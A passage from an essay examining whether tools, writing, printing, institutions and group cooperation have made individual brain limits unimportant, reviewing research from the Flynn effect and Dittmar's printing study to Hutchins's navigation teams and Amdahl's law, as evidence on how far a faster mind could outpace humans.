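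In some countries the rise in scores has stopped or reversed. In *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (2018), Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg found that Norwegian conscripts' scores rose for men born up to the mid-1970s and fell for those born later. Both trends appeared between brothers in the same family, so changes in which families had children cannot explain them. Elizabeth Dworak and colleagues (2023) found that US adults' scores in an online test fell between 2006 and 2018 on verbal reasoning and pattern problems, but rose on mentally rotating objects. A change in the brain's basic capacity would probably not push scores in opposite directions within twelve years.

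### Looking for the change in the brain itself

Judd and Kievit used another reform to look for a physical effect of schooling on the brain. In September 1972, England, Scotland and Wales raised the school leaving age from 15 to 16 for everyone born on or after 1 September 1957. People born within a few weeks of that date had similar childhoods, but only the younger ones had to stay in school until 16. If the extra year had a lasting effect on the brain, average brain measurements should jump at that birth date.

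Researchers examined brain scans of people in the UK Biobank, a large health study, taken about 46 years after the reform. None of the six whole-brain measures, which included volume, surface area and the thickness of the cortex, showed a jump with the extra year of school, and neither did any of the separate regions and nerve tracts they checked. When they compared only people born in August and September 1957, the data were about 12 to 18 times as probable if the extra year had no effect as if it had one.

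That last result is less decisive than it sounds. Only about 10 per cent of the people in the sample stayed at school because of the law, and the rest would have stayed anyway. An effect on that tenth would shift the average for the whole group by only a tenth as much, which is hard to detect in a comparison of just 230 people. The main analysis corrected for this dilution, but its estimates were less precise as a result. A change could also have involved connections too fine for the scanner to detect, or have faded over 46 years. People who learn to juggle, for example, show measurable changes in brain structure within months, and these often shrink later.

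The same scans show how a simple correlation can mislead. People with more years of education had a larger cortical surface, but the extra year required by law had not enlarged it. *Reevaluating the Role of Education in Cognitive Decline and Brain Aging*, a study of 33 countries, suggests why. It found that education was twice as strongly related to the space inside the skull as to the size of brain regions important for memory. That space reaches full size in childhood, so something other than the extra education must explain why people with more of it had larger heads.

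Learning to read may have a clearer effect on the brain than an extra year of school. *Why did humans surpass all other primates?* cites a study in which adults who had learned to read late had more grey matter in several areas than adults who could not read. More grey matter need not mean more nerve cells, since existing cells can grow more branches and connections. The same review describes a post-mortem study in which men with no more than four years of schooling and men with at least eight had similar numbers of nerve cells in the hippocampal region, which is important for memory.

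### Training working memory directly

School might have little effect on working memory because nobody designed lessons to improve it. Some training programmes are designed to improve it. In a common exercise, people watch a square move around a screen and say whether it is in the same place as it was two or three steps earlier. In 2008 Susanne Jaeggi and colleagues reported that several weeks of a version of this exercise improved people's scores on reasoning puzzles, which suggested that anyone could enlarge their working memory and become better at reasoning.

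Later evidence on working-memory training was mostly disappointing. Monica Melby-Lervåg, Thomas Redick and Charles Hulme (2016) reviewed 87 publications and found that people improved at the exercises and similar tasks. They found no convincing improvement in reasoning, reading or arithmetic when the comparison group had done some other activity instead of nothing. Similarly, mental abacus lessons improved Indian children's arithmetic but not their working memory.

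A 1980 experiment suggests that such training gives people skills specific to the material they practise. K. Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon described a student, S.F., who could at first repeat about seven digits after hearing them once. After more than 230 hours of practice, he could repeat 79. He was a keen runner and learned to remember groups of digits as running times, so that 3492 became three minutes and 49.2 seconds, nearly a world record for the mile. When the researchers gave him letters instead, he could repeat only about six.

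Eva Berger and colleagues (2025) found an exception to these disappointing results. In a study of 572 German first-graders, they replaced some ordinary lessons with a five-week training programme. The children who took it had better working memory and later did better on reasoning puzzles than their classmates, and three to four years afterwards they were 16 percentage points more likely to enter the academic track of secondary school. If other teams can repeat this, early training may do more than the adult studies suggest. The children might also have learned to concentrate better, which would help them use the working memory they already had.

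So far, there is clearer evidence that schooling changes how people use their brain's capacity than that it changes the capacity itself. This supports premise 2 of the argument against headroom, because people with much the same brains can do far more after an education. It supports premise 3 less strongly, because although educated people can pack more into each of the few units that working memory holds, they need years of study to do so.

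## What writing and printing did to the pace of progress

History offers a way to test how much writing and printing matter. Human biology changed very little between the first clay tablets and the steam engine, even if reading altered individual brains. In that time, writing and then printing transformed how people stored and copied knowledge. If these tools freed people from the limits of one brain, progress should have sped up after they arrived. The test is imperfect because much else changed at the same time and nobody can measure progress directly. Researchers instead count things that should accompany it, such as books, city dwellers and patents.

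### Writing began with accounts

The oldest known writing comes from Uruk, in what is now southern Iraq, where scribes began pressing signs into clay around 3300 BCE. Roughly nine in ten early tablets record goods such as barley, sheep and beer, and most of the rest are word lists for training scribes. The archaeologist Denise Schmandt-Besserat traced the signs to small clay tokens that people in the region had counted with for thousands of years. Many specialists accept this origin for the number signs but doubt it for most of the other signs.

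An official who handed out thousands of rations could not have remembered them all, and nobody could have checked his memory. Writing solved both problems, but scribes were slow to use it for much else. The earliest known literature dates from about 2600 BCE, roughly 700 years after the first accounting records.

Written records also let people study changes too slow to notice in one lifetime. In the second century BCE the Greek astronomer Hipparchus compared his measurement of the star Spica's position with one that Timocharis had made about 150 years earlier. Spica had moved about two degrees relative to the point where the Sun crosses the equator in autumn. The shift he had discovered comes from a slow wobble of the Earth's axis. Over a forty-year career it amounts to only about half a degree, which is hard to distinguish from measurement error with the naked eye, so he needed Timocharis's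 measurement to detect it.

In *Computational foundations of the human world* (2026), Hamilton, Yadav and colleagues describe writing as an external memory that saves a society from solving the same problem again. Hipparchus is a good example. But the paper proposes a research programme and does not measure how much writing sped anything up.

### Whether writing changed how people reason

In their 1963 essay *The Consequences of Literacy*, the anthropologist Jack Goody and the literary historian Ian Watt argued that people without writing unknowingly adjust the past to fit the present. They cited the state of Gonja, in what is now Ghana. Around 1900, people there said its founder had seven sons, each of whom ruled one of its seven divisions. Sixty years later, two divisions had disappeared, and people said the founder had five sons.

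Only the written record from 1900 revealed the change. Goody and Watt thought that once people could compare two accounts and find contradictions, they would become more sceptical, separate history from myth and eventually develop formal logic. They believed this had happened in ancient Greece after the alphabet made reading easier to learn. Walter Ong went further in *Orality and Literacy* (1982), arguing that writing restructures consciousness and that long chains of analytical reasoning depend on it.

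The timing makes it hard to accept writing as a complete explanation for the rise of logic. The Greeks had an alphabet by the eighth century BCE, but Aristotle did not write his works on logic until the fourth. The Phoenicians, from whom the Greeks took most of their letters, left no comparable works on logic. In India, Pāṇini composed a grammar of Sanskrit with about 4,000 interlocking rules, and scholars still disagree about whether he used writing. His students learned the rules by heart, so a system this abstract could at least survive without books.

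Scribner and Cole's research among the Vai, who can learn to read without going to school, also found that literacy brought no general improvement in reasoning. Goody later said that "implications" would have been a better word than "consequences" in the essay's title. Writing lets people compare statements made at different times, but they still need a reason to look for contradictions, and teachers or rivals who care about the answer. The evidence that writing helps people store information is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it changes how they reason.

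### More books at lower prices

Printing is easier to study because many of the books survive. Before Johannes Gutenberg set up his press in Mainz, Germany, in about 1450, one person needed about a year to copy a Bible, according to *The impact of the printing press in Europe* (2024), a set of lecture slides. With Gutenberg's method, a printer could arrange separate metal letters into a page, ink them, press them onto hundreds of sheets and then reuse them.

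In *Charting the “Rise of the West”*, Buringh and van Zanden (2009) estimated how many books western Europe produced from the sixth century to the eighteenth. Output grew by about 1 per cent a year on average. Our World in Data quotes their estimate that Europeans produced about 3 million books in 1550 alone, more than all the manuscripts produced in the fourteenth century.

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in book production* used the same estimates to compare growth before and after the press. Output doubled about every 104 years before printing and about every 43 years afterwards, which amounts to fivefold growth each century. Printing therefore accelerated growth that had already lasted for centuries, as monasteries, universities and growing towns created demand for books.

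The manuscript figures are uncertain because Buringh and van Zanden had to correct heavily for the places and periods whose manuscripts were more likely to survive. For printed books, they counted titles in library catalogues and multiplied by an assumed print run, which rose from 100 copies in the 1450s to 500 by 1500 and 1,000 by 1800. These print runs are cautious estimates, and many books have disappeared completely, so the real increase after printing was probably larger.

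Books also became cheaper. *Information Technology and Economic Change* (Dittmar 2011) cites estimates that prices fell by two-thirds between 1450 and 1500. Dutch book prices then halved by 1800. AI Impacts cites an estimate that the labour cost per copy fell by a factor of 341, far more than the price did. Prices fell less partly because printers still had to buy expensive paper and pay for type and presses long before they sold any books.

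Cheap printed books took a long time to reach everyone. Thomas Platter, a Swiss schoolmaster born in 1499, recalled a school where nine teachers lectured at once in the same room and nobody had a printed book, more than fifty years after Gutenberg's invention. The pupils wrote down each text from dictation before anyone explained it.

### Cities with presses and cities without

Dittmar looked for an economic effect by comparing cities. He identified 205 that had a press by 1500, out of 1,811 in the countries he listed, and tracked their populations for as long as records allowed. He used city growth as an indirect measure of prosperity because there are few records of wages and none of income for individual cities. More people died in cities than were born there, so a city could grow only by attracting migrants, who usually came for work.

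Between 1400 and 1500, cities that later had presses grew no faster than similar cities without them. Between 1500 and 1600, they grew by an extra 0.19 log points, so they ended the century about 21 per cent larger than they would otherwise have been. This comparison allows for differences in size, location, government and universities.

Printers might still have chosen cities that were about to boom. To address this, Dittmar used distance from Mainz as an instrument, a factor that affects whether a city gets a press but has no other connection with its later growth. Casting good metal type required a precise mixture of lead, tin and antimony, which printers tried to keep secret, and the first known published instructions appeared only in 1540. Nearly all the early printers were Germans, and most had learned from Gutenberg, his partners or their former apprentices. Cities near Mainz were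 therefore more likely to get a press early, for reasons that had little to do with their prospects.

Before printing, cities closer to Mainz were not growing significantly faster, and they were not significantly larger or more likely to have a university. When Dittmar used distance from Mainz as the instrument, the estimated effect of a press rose to 0.58 log points, or 78 per cent extra growth over the century. He repeated the analysis with distance from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice and Wittenberg, and none of these gave a significant result.

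The 78 per cent estimate is very imprecise, however, with a 95 per cent range from about 1 per cent to more than 200. Zhao (2023), in *Rethinking “Distance From”*, also challenges the method, arguing from historical data that distance did not determine who had access to printing. Zhao's simulations show that distance from a city often appears to predict an outcome when there is no real connection. Dittmar's original comparison, which found an extra 21 per cent, is therefore the safer of the two estimates, although the cities that printers chose may have had some unknown advantage that it does not account for.

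The growth advantage came almost entirely from port cities. Among cities without a port, those with a press grew only slightly faster, and the difference could have been due to chance. Dittmar's explanation is that merchants profited most from what the presses printed. The first known printed mathematics book, the *Treviso Arithmetic* of 1478, taught commercial calculation, and hundreds of manuals on bookkeeping, interest and currency exchange followed. These books spread written methods of calculation, which let clerks work on paper instead of in their heads.

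None of this evidence measures scientific progress, since a city could double in size because its merchants kept better accounts, without any scientific discovery. Dittmar thinks printing did less to spread industrial techniques, which usually travelled with skilled workers. Economists have also found no sign that the press affected the productivity of whole countries, perhaps because books were a tiny part of the economy or because the benefits were local.

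Queiró (2018), in *Knowledge and Growth*, examined which subjects of books predicted city growth. He matched 5.5 million book records from ten countries, dated 1450 to 1800, with their cities of publication. Books on technology and finance predicted later growth most strongly, while religion and literature, which made up most of the sample, did not reliably predict it. Science as a whole did not either, but chemistry and geology did, probably because they were useful in manufacturing and mining. Only 12 per cent of the records gave a subject, so Queiró adjusted the totals to estimate the rest. His results suggest that the subjects of books mattered more than the quantity printed. They do not show how much printing helped scientists make discoveries, because a discovery can be important long before it makes any city grow.

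### Eisenstein, Johns and the scientific revolution

The historian Elizabeth Eisenstein made the best-known argument that printing transformed science in *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979). A scribe who copied a star table usually added errors, and the next scribe added more. A printer could give hundreds of astronomers the same table and correct the next edition when they reported mistakes. Scholars could also own many books and compare them instead of travelling from library to library.

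The Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe is one of Eisenstein's main examples. In 1563, aged 16, he watched Jupiter and Saturn pass close together and checked the date against printed tables. The older tables, in Ptolemy's tradition, were wrong by about a month, and those based on Copernicus were wrong by several days. He concluded that astronomy needed better observations and spent much of his life making them. Eisenstein argues that a teenager before printing would have been very unlikely to have both sets of tables.

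Adrian Johns disagreed in *The Nature of the Book* (1998), arguing that printing alone did not make early books reliable. Printers pirated one another's work, introduced errors and corrected pages halfway through a print run, so copies of the same edition could differ. Readers had to decide which printers to trust. In 1712, for instance, Isaac Newton and Edmond Halley published the star catalogue of John Flamsteed, the Astronomer Royal, against his wishes. Flamsteed thought it was full of mistakes, and he later got hold of 300 of the 400 copies and burned them.

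Johns argued that people made print trustworthy over many decades through trade rules, reputations and organisations such as the Royal Society. Eisenstein replied in 2002 that he had said too little about manuscripts, the necessary comparison for printed books. A pirated star table might be worse than the original edition but still better than a tenth-generation manuscript copy, and far easier to find.

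The two accounts are compatible on most points. Printing meant that hundreds of astronomers could consult identical tables, and organisations gave those astronomers reasons to check the tables and ways to settle disputes. The accounts differ on whether printing or organisations deserve more credit. European history alone cannot settle this, because Europe acquired printing and scientific societies only once, in that order.

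### Printing in China and Korea

If printing were enough to cause a scientific revolution, China or Korea should have had one before Europe. East Asian printers were carving whole pages into wooden blocks by the eighth century, and a Chinese copy of the Diamond Sutra, a Buddhist text, is dated 868. In the 1040s Bi Sheng made movable type from baked clay. Korean printers used metal type to produce the *Jikji*, another Buddhist book, in 1377, 78 years before Gutenberg finished his Bible.

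China became more inventive as printing spread. Under the Song dynasty (960–1279), engineers developed gunpowder weapons and sailors began to use the magnetic compass. But progress did not keep accelerating the way it did in Europe after 1600.

Differences in how people used printing may explain part of this. A Chinese printer needed thousands of characters, so carving a page was often cheaper than making and sorting type. In Korea the royal court controlled most metal type and printed small editions for officials. King Sejong introduced an alphabet in the 1440s that could have made printing and reading much easier, but educated Koreans kept writing mainly in Chinese characters for centuries. China's civil service examinations rewarded knowledge of the classics, which gave ambitious readers little reason to study nature.

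In *Book Production and the Onset of Modern Economic Growth*, Baten and van Zanden found that western European countries published far more titles per person than China or Japan in the late eighteenth century. The last two columns of the table use rough population figures to estimate how many titles each country published in total.

| Country | Titles per million people a year | Approximate population | Implied titles a year |
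|---|---|---|---|
| China | 3 | 300 million | 900 |
| Japan | 7 | 30 million | 200 |
| Great Britain | 198 | 10 million | 2,000 |
| Netherlands | 538 | 2 million | 1,100 |

The gap between China and the Netherlands is enormous per person but small in total. The total matters too, because one person's use of an idea does not stop others from using it, and educated people throughout China shared a written language. Baten and van Zanden counted only new titles and changed editions, so their figures leave out the additional copies that a Chinese publisher could print for decades from stored carved blocks.

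So a shortage of books is unlikely to be the whole reason China did not have a scientific revolution. What the books contained, who could afford them and whether anyone gained by challenging them may have mattered more. The Asian evidence supports Johns on this point, since the same basic invention had very different results under different institutions.

### Opening and closing access to knowledge

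Modern cases are easier to interpret because researchers can find situations where access to knowledge changed suddenly for some people but not for others.

Jeffrey Furman, Markus Nagler and Martin Watzinger studied patent libraries in the United States. Patents describe how inventions work, but before the internet, reading them usually meant travelling to the patent office near Washington or to one of a few libraries. The government opened many more patent libraries after 1975. Furman and his colleagues found that local patenting then rose by 8 to 20 per cent compared with similar regions. Inventors near the new libraries also began to draw more on ideas from distant places, which suggests they were reading the patents. A patent can protect a trivial invention, so the increase in useful inventions may have been smaller.

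Barbara Biasi and Petra Moser studied what happened when science books became cheaper. During the Second World War, the US government allowed American publishers to reprint German science books without the copyright owners' permission. The price of Beilstein, a huge chemistry handbook, fell from about $2,000 to $400. Biasi and Moser compared the reprinted books with Swiss ones, which were still under normal copyright, and found that researchers cited the German books more after the reprinting. The increase came partly from scientists at less wealthy universities, who previously had less access.

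The opposite happened in the First World War, when fighting cut scientists in the Allied countries off from those in Germany and its allies. A boycott of German scientists continued into the 1920s. Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger compared scientists who had relied on leading research from abroad with those who had relied on leading research from home. After 1914 the first group published fewer papers in top journals, produced less work that led to Nobel nominations and introduced fewer new scientific terms that later appeared in patents. Both groups lived through the war, so general disruption does not explain the difference.

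The best research mattered most. Productivity fell twice as much among scientists who had depended on the top 1 per cent of foreign research as among those who had depended on the top 3 per cent. The most productive scientists also lost the most in absolute terms. They may simply have had more output to lose, or capable people may gain more from access to the same research. If the second explanation is right, better access to knowledge would make differences between minds matter more, which would weaken the argument that tools have made individual brains unimportant.

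### Why the gains took so long

People achieved all these gains without better brains, as the argument against headroom predicts. But writing and printing relieved only some of the limits. They reduced how much knowledge was lost when people died and made texts cheap to copy, but people still could not copy a trained reader. A press could turn out 500 identical textbooks, but 500 people still had to study them. As the number of books grew, newcomers might also need to learn more before they could add anything.

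The delays were also long. Europeans had been printing for about 250 years before books on technology became common in the eighteenth century. The patent libraries, by contrast, raised patenting within years, because the people who used them already had laboratories, companies and a legal system that rewarded invention. This suggests that much of the earlier delay came from the time it took to build institutions, and a faster mind might have had to wait for those too. But people also needed years to learn from the new books and often a generation to abandon old ideas, which may explain part of the delay. A mind that read and learned a thousand times faster could have shortened that part considerably, though we cannot tell from history by how much, because all the readers were human.

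## How groups and institutions combine many brains

Books and patents let people use what others discovered years ago. People working together can also divide a task so that nobody has to hold all of it in mind. Researchers use the term distributed cognition for mental work that several people and their instruments share. One of the best-known studies of it is about how sailors work out their ship's position.

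### Fixing a ship's position

Edwin Hutchins, a psychologist and anthropologist, began studying navigation teams in 1984 while working for a US Navy research centre, and published a book about them, *Cognition in the Wild*, in 1995. On the open sea, one person usually navigates alone. Hutchins writes in *Learning to navigate* (1993) that near a port, the calculations may be more than any one person can manage, so a team takes over.

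Keller and Bazerman (1996), in *Review Symposium*, describe how this worked on a helicopter carrier that Hutchins calls the Palau. Up to ten people repeated these steps, usually every three minutes:

1. On a signal, two observers, one on each side of the ship, sight three landmarks through a telescopic device and read the direction of each, called its bearing, from a compass scale.
2. They report the bearings over an intercom to a recorder, who writes them in a log and repeats them aloud.
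3. A plotter uses a tool like a protractor to draw the three bearings as lines on a chart. The ship is inside the small triangle where they cross.
4. The navigator and an assistant check the chart and the log and give orders to the helmsman.

| Person | What they hold in mind | What their equipment holds |
|---|---|---|
| Observer | Which landmark to sight, and a three-digit number | The compass keeps track of north |
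| Recorder | The number just reported | The log keeps every bearing |
| Plotter | Which direction each number means | The chart keeps the landmarks and the ship's past positions |
| Navigator | Whether the result makes sense and what to do next | The chart and the log |

The ship's position appears only on the chart, once all the numbers are combined there. An observer can do the job without knowing where the ship is, and nobody is aware of everything going on.

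Two lines are enough to give a position. The third reveals mistakes, because one wrong bearing makes the triangle larger. If an observer reads 150 degrees instead of 140 for a landmark three nautical miles away, the line misses the ship by almost a kilometre. Seifert and Hutchins, in *Learning from Error*, report that the teams they watched made surprisingly many mistakes but caught nearly all of them. People start with the simplest jobs and move up, so a plotter has usually been an observer and can guess what went wrong. Teams are worst at catching mistakes when they are busiest, because people then make more of them and have less attention for other people's. Some ships appoint an evaluator who only watches for errors, but this leaves one fewer person to do the work.

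How much this shows about the limits of one brain is debatable. Shalizi, in *Naval Collective Intelligence*, points out that one person can do the whole job if not too rushed. The team therefore overcomes one person's limits of speed and attention, but it doesn't understand anything that one member could not. Shalizi also sees nothing in Hutchins's evidence that requires a group to have a mind of its own.

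Hutchins's best reply is an emergency in which a ship's main compass failed. The team had to calculate each bearing by adding four numbers, including the heading on a magnetic compass and two corrections to it. Its members gradually settled into an efficient way of sharing the sums. Hutchins (1991) argues in *Organizing Work by Adaptation* that the organisation discovered this solution before any of its members did. Each person had only adjusted to what the people nearby seemed to need, much as Greenlandic hunters arrived at the keel without designing it. This shows that groups can find arrangements that nobody intended, although individual brains made every adjustment.

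### The cost of talking

People who share a task have to communicate, and speech is slow. Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency*, found that speakers convey about 39 bits a second on average, whatever their language. According to CNRS's *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*, a syllable carries between 5 and 8 bits in the 17 languages studied. Speakers of languages with less information per syllable talk faster. Conveying 39 bits takes about eight syllables at 5 bits each and about five at 8 bits each.

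This is roughly four times the typist's 10 bits a second, but the two figures are not directly comparable. Shannon's estimate for English accounted for long stretches of earlier text, which make the next letter easier to guess, while Coupé's team accounted only for the previous syllable.

Reciting the 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> bits that a brain might store would take about 400,000 years at 39 bits a second. Nobody needs to pass on most of that, and someone who already knows the subject can learn a great deal from a few words. The three digits an observer reports carry only about 8 or 9 bits, but the plotter needs nothing more from the observer because the rest is on the chart. Explaining something unfamiliar takes much longer. Smith argues in Noahpinion that people can collaborate only on patterns simple enough to explain to one another in words, and he expects AI to work with patterns that are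 too complex for that.

Larger groups also have more pairs of people who might need to talk. A group of n people has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 people have 45 and 100 people have 4,950. Organisations use hierarchy to reduce the number of pairs that need to talk. If 100 people form ten teams of ten, and only the team leaders talk to other teams, there are 45 such pairs in each team and another 45 among the leaders, or 495 altogether.

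However, a question for someone in another team has to pass through two leaders. If each leader passes on 80 per cent of the relevant detail, only 64 per cent arrives. Each leader also has 18 people to talk to, twice as many as anyone else, so the whole organisation can be left waiting for them.

Specialisation reduces what people need to tell one another. In an example from Hamilton and colleagues, a marketing department doesn't have to understand manufacturing in detail. But specialists can miss a mistake that lies between their fields. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one team's software reported the effect of the thrusters in pound-force seconds, while another team's software treated the figures as newton-seconds. Each program did its arithmetic correctly, but the navigators worked with figures about 4.45 times too small.

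Despite these drawbacks, institutions achieve things that once seemed impossible to organise. Shalizi imagines an ordinary American town of 200,000 people, with its hospital, schools, banks and fire service. He thinks running any one of these, even to a standard that residents complain about, would have taken the full attention of the ablest Roman governor. He attributes the difference mainly to mass literacy, along with forms, files and standard procedures, which let people coordinate without discussing every case. He offers this as a rough explanation and has no measurements to support it.

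Groups do not always work better when their members communicate more, according to UC San Diego's *Cognition in the Wild Ch. 5*, a reading guide to Hutchins's book. In Hutchins's computer simulations, members who influenced one another strongly from the start tended to agree on an interpretation before they had considered enough evidence, and then to discount anything that contradicted it.

### Kasparov against the World

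In 1999 Garry Kasparov, the leading chess player of the time, played a game over the internet against a team of more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries. Four players aged 14 to 19 recommended moves, anyone could discuss them on a forum, and the team then voted on each move. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months.

Yudkowsky cites the game in his reply to Chollet, which MIRI published. He argues that one brain beat thousands of times as much brain matter, so human minds combine very inefficiently, presumably because speech carries so little information.

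The game is weaker evidence than that ratio suggests, because most of the 50,000 contributed little beyond a vote. From the tenth move to the fiftieth, the team always chose the move Irina Krush recommended. Krush, a 15-year-old, collected other people's ideas in a growing tree of possible moves and replies. Kasparov was in effect playing against one well-advised analyst and a few dozen dedicated helpers. The team also used chess programs and got suggestions from Russian grandmasters, while Kasparov sometimes consulted two advisers and could read the team's plans on its public forum.

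Kasparov later said he had never put so much effort into a game. In 1996 another champion, Anatoly Karpov, had easily beaten a crowd of internet voters who had much less guidance. The two games suggest that organisation matters more than the number of voters, though two games against different champions can't prove much.

Chess may also be a poor task for a crowd, since the team has to agree on one move at a time. In 2009 the mathematician Timothy Gowers invited readers of his blog to help find a new proof of a known theorem. Within 37 days, 27 people wrote about 800 comments and found the core of a proof. In mathematics one person can suggest a step and the others can check it without taking a vote.

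### Testing the intelligence of groups

Anita Woolley and colleagues asked in 2010 whether some groups are generally more capable than others, as some individuals are. They gave 699 people, working in groups of two to five, tasks that included puzzles, brainstorming and negotiation. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the rest. A single factor, which the team named the collective intelligence factor, accounted for about 43 per cent of the differences in the groups' scores.

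Surprisingly, this factor had little to do with the members' intelligence. It was more closely related to how evenly they took turns speaking and how well they could judge emotions from photographs of people's eyes. If this is right, a group could become considerably more capable without any of its members becoming more intelligent.

Other psychologists got different results. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta (2017) tested 312 people in three studies and found that members' own IQ scores accounted for about 80 per cent of the differences between groups. Taking turns made no reliable difference. The same year, Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed earlier data and found little support for a single factor. They pointed out that a few groups making no effort would score badly on every task, which could look like the effect of one general ability.

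Woolley and her co-authors answered in 2021 with an analysis of 1,356 groups from 22 studies. They again found a single factor, and reported that how a group worked together predicted its score on that factor better than its members' skill did. Researchers still disagree about the role of individual ability. All these studies compare small groups with one another, so none shows how many ordinary people it would take to match one far more capable mind.

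### The burden of knowledge

Specialists still have to learn their field, and there is more to learn every decade. Chollet himself writes, in the essay that MIRI quotes, that training takes longer as knowledge expands and that researchers' fields become narrower. The economist Benjamin Jones calls this the burden of knowledge. Each generation can respond by studying longer, covering less ground, or both, and people who cover less ground need more colleagues.

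Jones found all these trends among American inventors. Their age at first patent rose by about 0.6 years a decade, they became less likely to switch fields, and their teams grew by about 17 per cent a decade. He also found that Nobel Prize winners and famous inventors at the end of the twentieth century were about eight years older when they started producing major ideas than their predecessors at its beginning, and they did not make up for the delay later in life.

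Teams might have grown for reasons other than the burden of knowledge, such as email or expensive equipment. Ajay Agrawal, Avi Goldfarb and Florenta Teodoridis used the collapse of the Soviet Union to separate these explanations. Soviet mathematicians had been far ahead in some subfields, but much of their work was hard to get in the West until the collapse. Mathematicians in those subfields suddenly had more to learn, and their teams grew more than teams in subfields where the Soviets had been weak, even though email had reached both.

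### Whether the easy ideas have run out

Research as a whole also seems to yield less per researcher than it used to. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues measured research productivity as the growth rate of a technology or economy divided by the number of researchers working on it. The number of transistors on a computer chip has doubled about every two years for decades, but keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. For the US economy as a whole, research productivity halved about every 13 years.

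Part of this fall comes from measuring growth in percentages. Going from a thousand transistors to two thousand counts the same as going from a billion to two billion. Thomas Philippon, another economist, argues that an economy's productivity usually rises by a steady amount rather than a steady percentage. That would fit Chollet's view that progress is roughly linear. It would also mean that constant percentage growth gets harder to achieve every year, even if researchers are as effective as ever.

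The burden of knowledge could explain a real decline, but so could the simpler fact that people tend to find the easiest ideas first and leave harder ones for later researchers. Chipmakers, for instance, now work with features only a few dozen atoms wide, and the size of atoms limits how much further those features can shrink, however much engineers learn. Yudkowsky accepts that physics may be running out of discoveries within reach, though he mostly blames bureaucracy for the slowdown.

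These explanations have different implications for headroom. If the main problem is how long people take to learn, a mind that could master a field in a week would avoid most of it. If the easy ideas have already been found, that mind would face the same hard problems as everyone else, and its advantage would come from searching faster or understanding more at once. The Soviet case is good evidence that extra knowledge makes teams larger, but it does not show how much of the fall in research productivity comes from the time people spend learning. Both causes probably contribute, and nobody has measured the share of each.

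### Know-how that nobody wrote down

Organisations can do some things that a newcomer couldn't learn from any book. Smith's example is the German company Zeiss, which makes mirrors for the machines that print advanced computer chips. If one of these mirrors were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre tall. Smith claims that nobody, even inside the company, knows how Zeiss makes them so smooth. Its employees rely on a huge number of small tricks. Each employee knows different ones, and they often don't notice they are using them.

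Smith's evidence is that nobody has copied the mirrors. He reasons that if a blueprint or a few former employees could explain the process, China would have stolen the blueprint or hired the employees. But a competitor would also need specialised equipment, good suppliers and a customer willing to pay for years of practice, so unwritten tricks may be only part of the obstacle. Smith thinks companies could capture such know-how by recording their workers with smart glasses and sensors and having AI analyse the data, though he presents this only as a possibility.

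The American nuclear weapons programme provides a clearer case. In the 2000s its engineers needed to make a material code-named Fogbank, which the country had stopped producing around 1989. Few records survived, and most of the experienced staff had left. The engineers rebuilt the process, but the material did not come out right. They eventually discovered that the original version had depended on an impurity in one of the ingredients, which modern purification was removing. The original workers did not know that the impurity mattered, so they could not have written it down or told their successors.

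## What must still pass through a single brain

Some steps still happen inside one person's head, even though institutions spread work over many people and machines do most of the calculating. Suppose a health officer wants to find out what made 60 of 200 wedding guests ill. She has an online questionnaire, statistical software, a laboratory and experienced colleagues, but no AI system.

The investigator has to choose the question. If she asks only about the food, she will not learn that most of the ill guests had swum in the hotel pool. When the software calculates that people who ate the chicken were three times as likely to fall ill, with a margin of error from 1.1 to 8 times, she has to understand that this is weak evidence. She also has to relate several facts at once, for example that most people who ate the chicken also ate the salad, which had been standing in the sun. People can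 relate only about four variables in this way, even with all the data in front of them. Finally, she has to judge whether the answer makes sense. If the laboratory finds a bacterium that takes two days to cause symptoms, but the guests fell ill within three hours, the bacterium probably did not make them ill.

A colleague could take over any of these steps, but the colleague's brain has the same limits. The officer can do them only because she spent years learning how, and this learning tends to take longer as knowledge grows.

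### How a small share of the work can hold back the rest

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a job brings less and less benefit, because the other parts come to take up most of the time. He was writing about computers with many processors, but his reasoning applies to any job with a fast part and a slow part. Amdahl's law gives the overall gain:

S = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/k)

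- S is how many times faster the whole job runs.
- h is the share of the original time that the tools do not speed up, which here is the work done in the head.
- k is how many times faster the tools make everything else.

Suppose the officer's investigation would take 100 hours with pencil and paper, of which she spends 20 thinking and 80 collecting, copying and calculating. If tools do the 80 hours of work a hundred times faster, that part takes 0.8 hours and the whole investigation takes 20.8, which is about 4.8 times faster. Even infinitely fast tools would leave the 20 hours of thinking, so they could make the investigation at most five times faster.

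If something also did the thinking ten times faster, the thinking would take 2 hours instead of 20, and the whole investigation would take 2.8 hours, about 36 times faster than with pencil and paper. The table gives the same calculation for other jobs.

| Share of the job done in the head | Gain with tools 100 times faster | Highest possible gain from tools alone | Gain if thinking is also 10 times faster |
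|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2 | 18 |
| 20% | 4.8 | 5 | 36 |
| 5% | 17 | 20 | 69 |
| 1% | 50 | 100 | 92 |

Without tools, thinking ten times faster would cut the officer's work only from 100 hours to 82, making her about 1.2 times as fast. With tools, it would cut the work from 20.8 hours to 2.8, making her more than seven times as fast. Good tools can therefore make the speed of a brain matter more, because thinking takes up most of the remaining time. This counts against the idea that tools make the brain's limits unimportant, at least for a job whose steps stay the same.

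Often the steps change. A laboratory can now read a bacterium's complete genome. If samples from the patients and the kitchen's chicken match almost exactly, the officer no longer has to work out who ate what. The tool has removed some of the thinking instead of speeding up the work around it. People also use faster tools to take on larger jobs, as the computer scientist John Gustafson pointed out in 1988. The officer might compare her samples with thousands from across the country and discover a much bigger outbreak, with little more thinking than before.

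Experiments and materials also cause delays. If the laboratory needs another 20 hours to grow the bacteria, the original job takes 120 hours. Fast tools and tenfold faster thinking reduce it to 22.8 hours, which makes the job about 5.3 times faster instead of 36. A faster mind could not shorten the 20 hours, though it could do other work while waiting.

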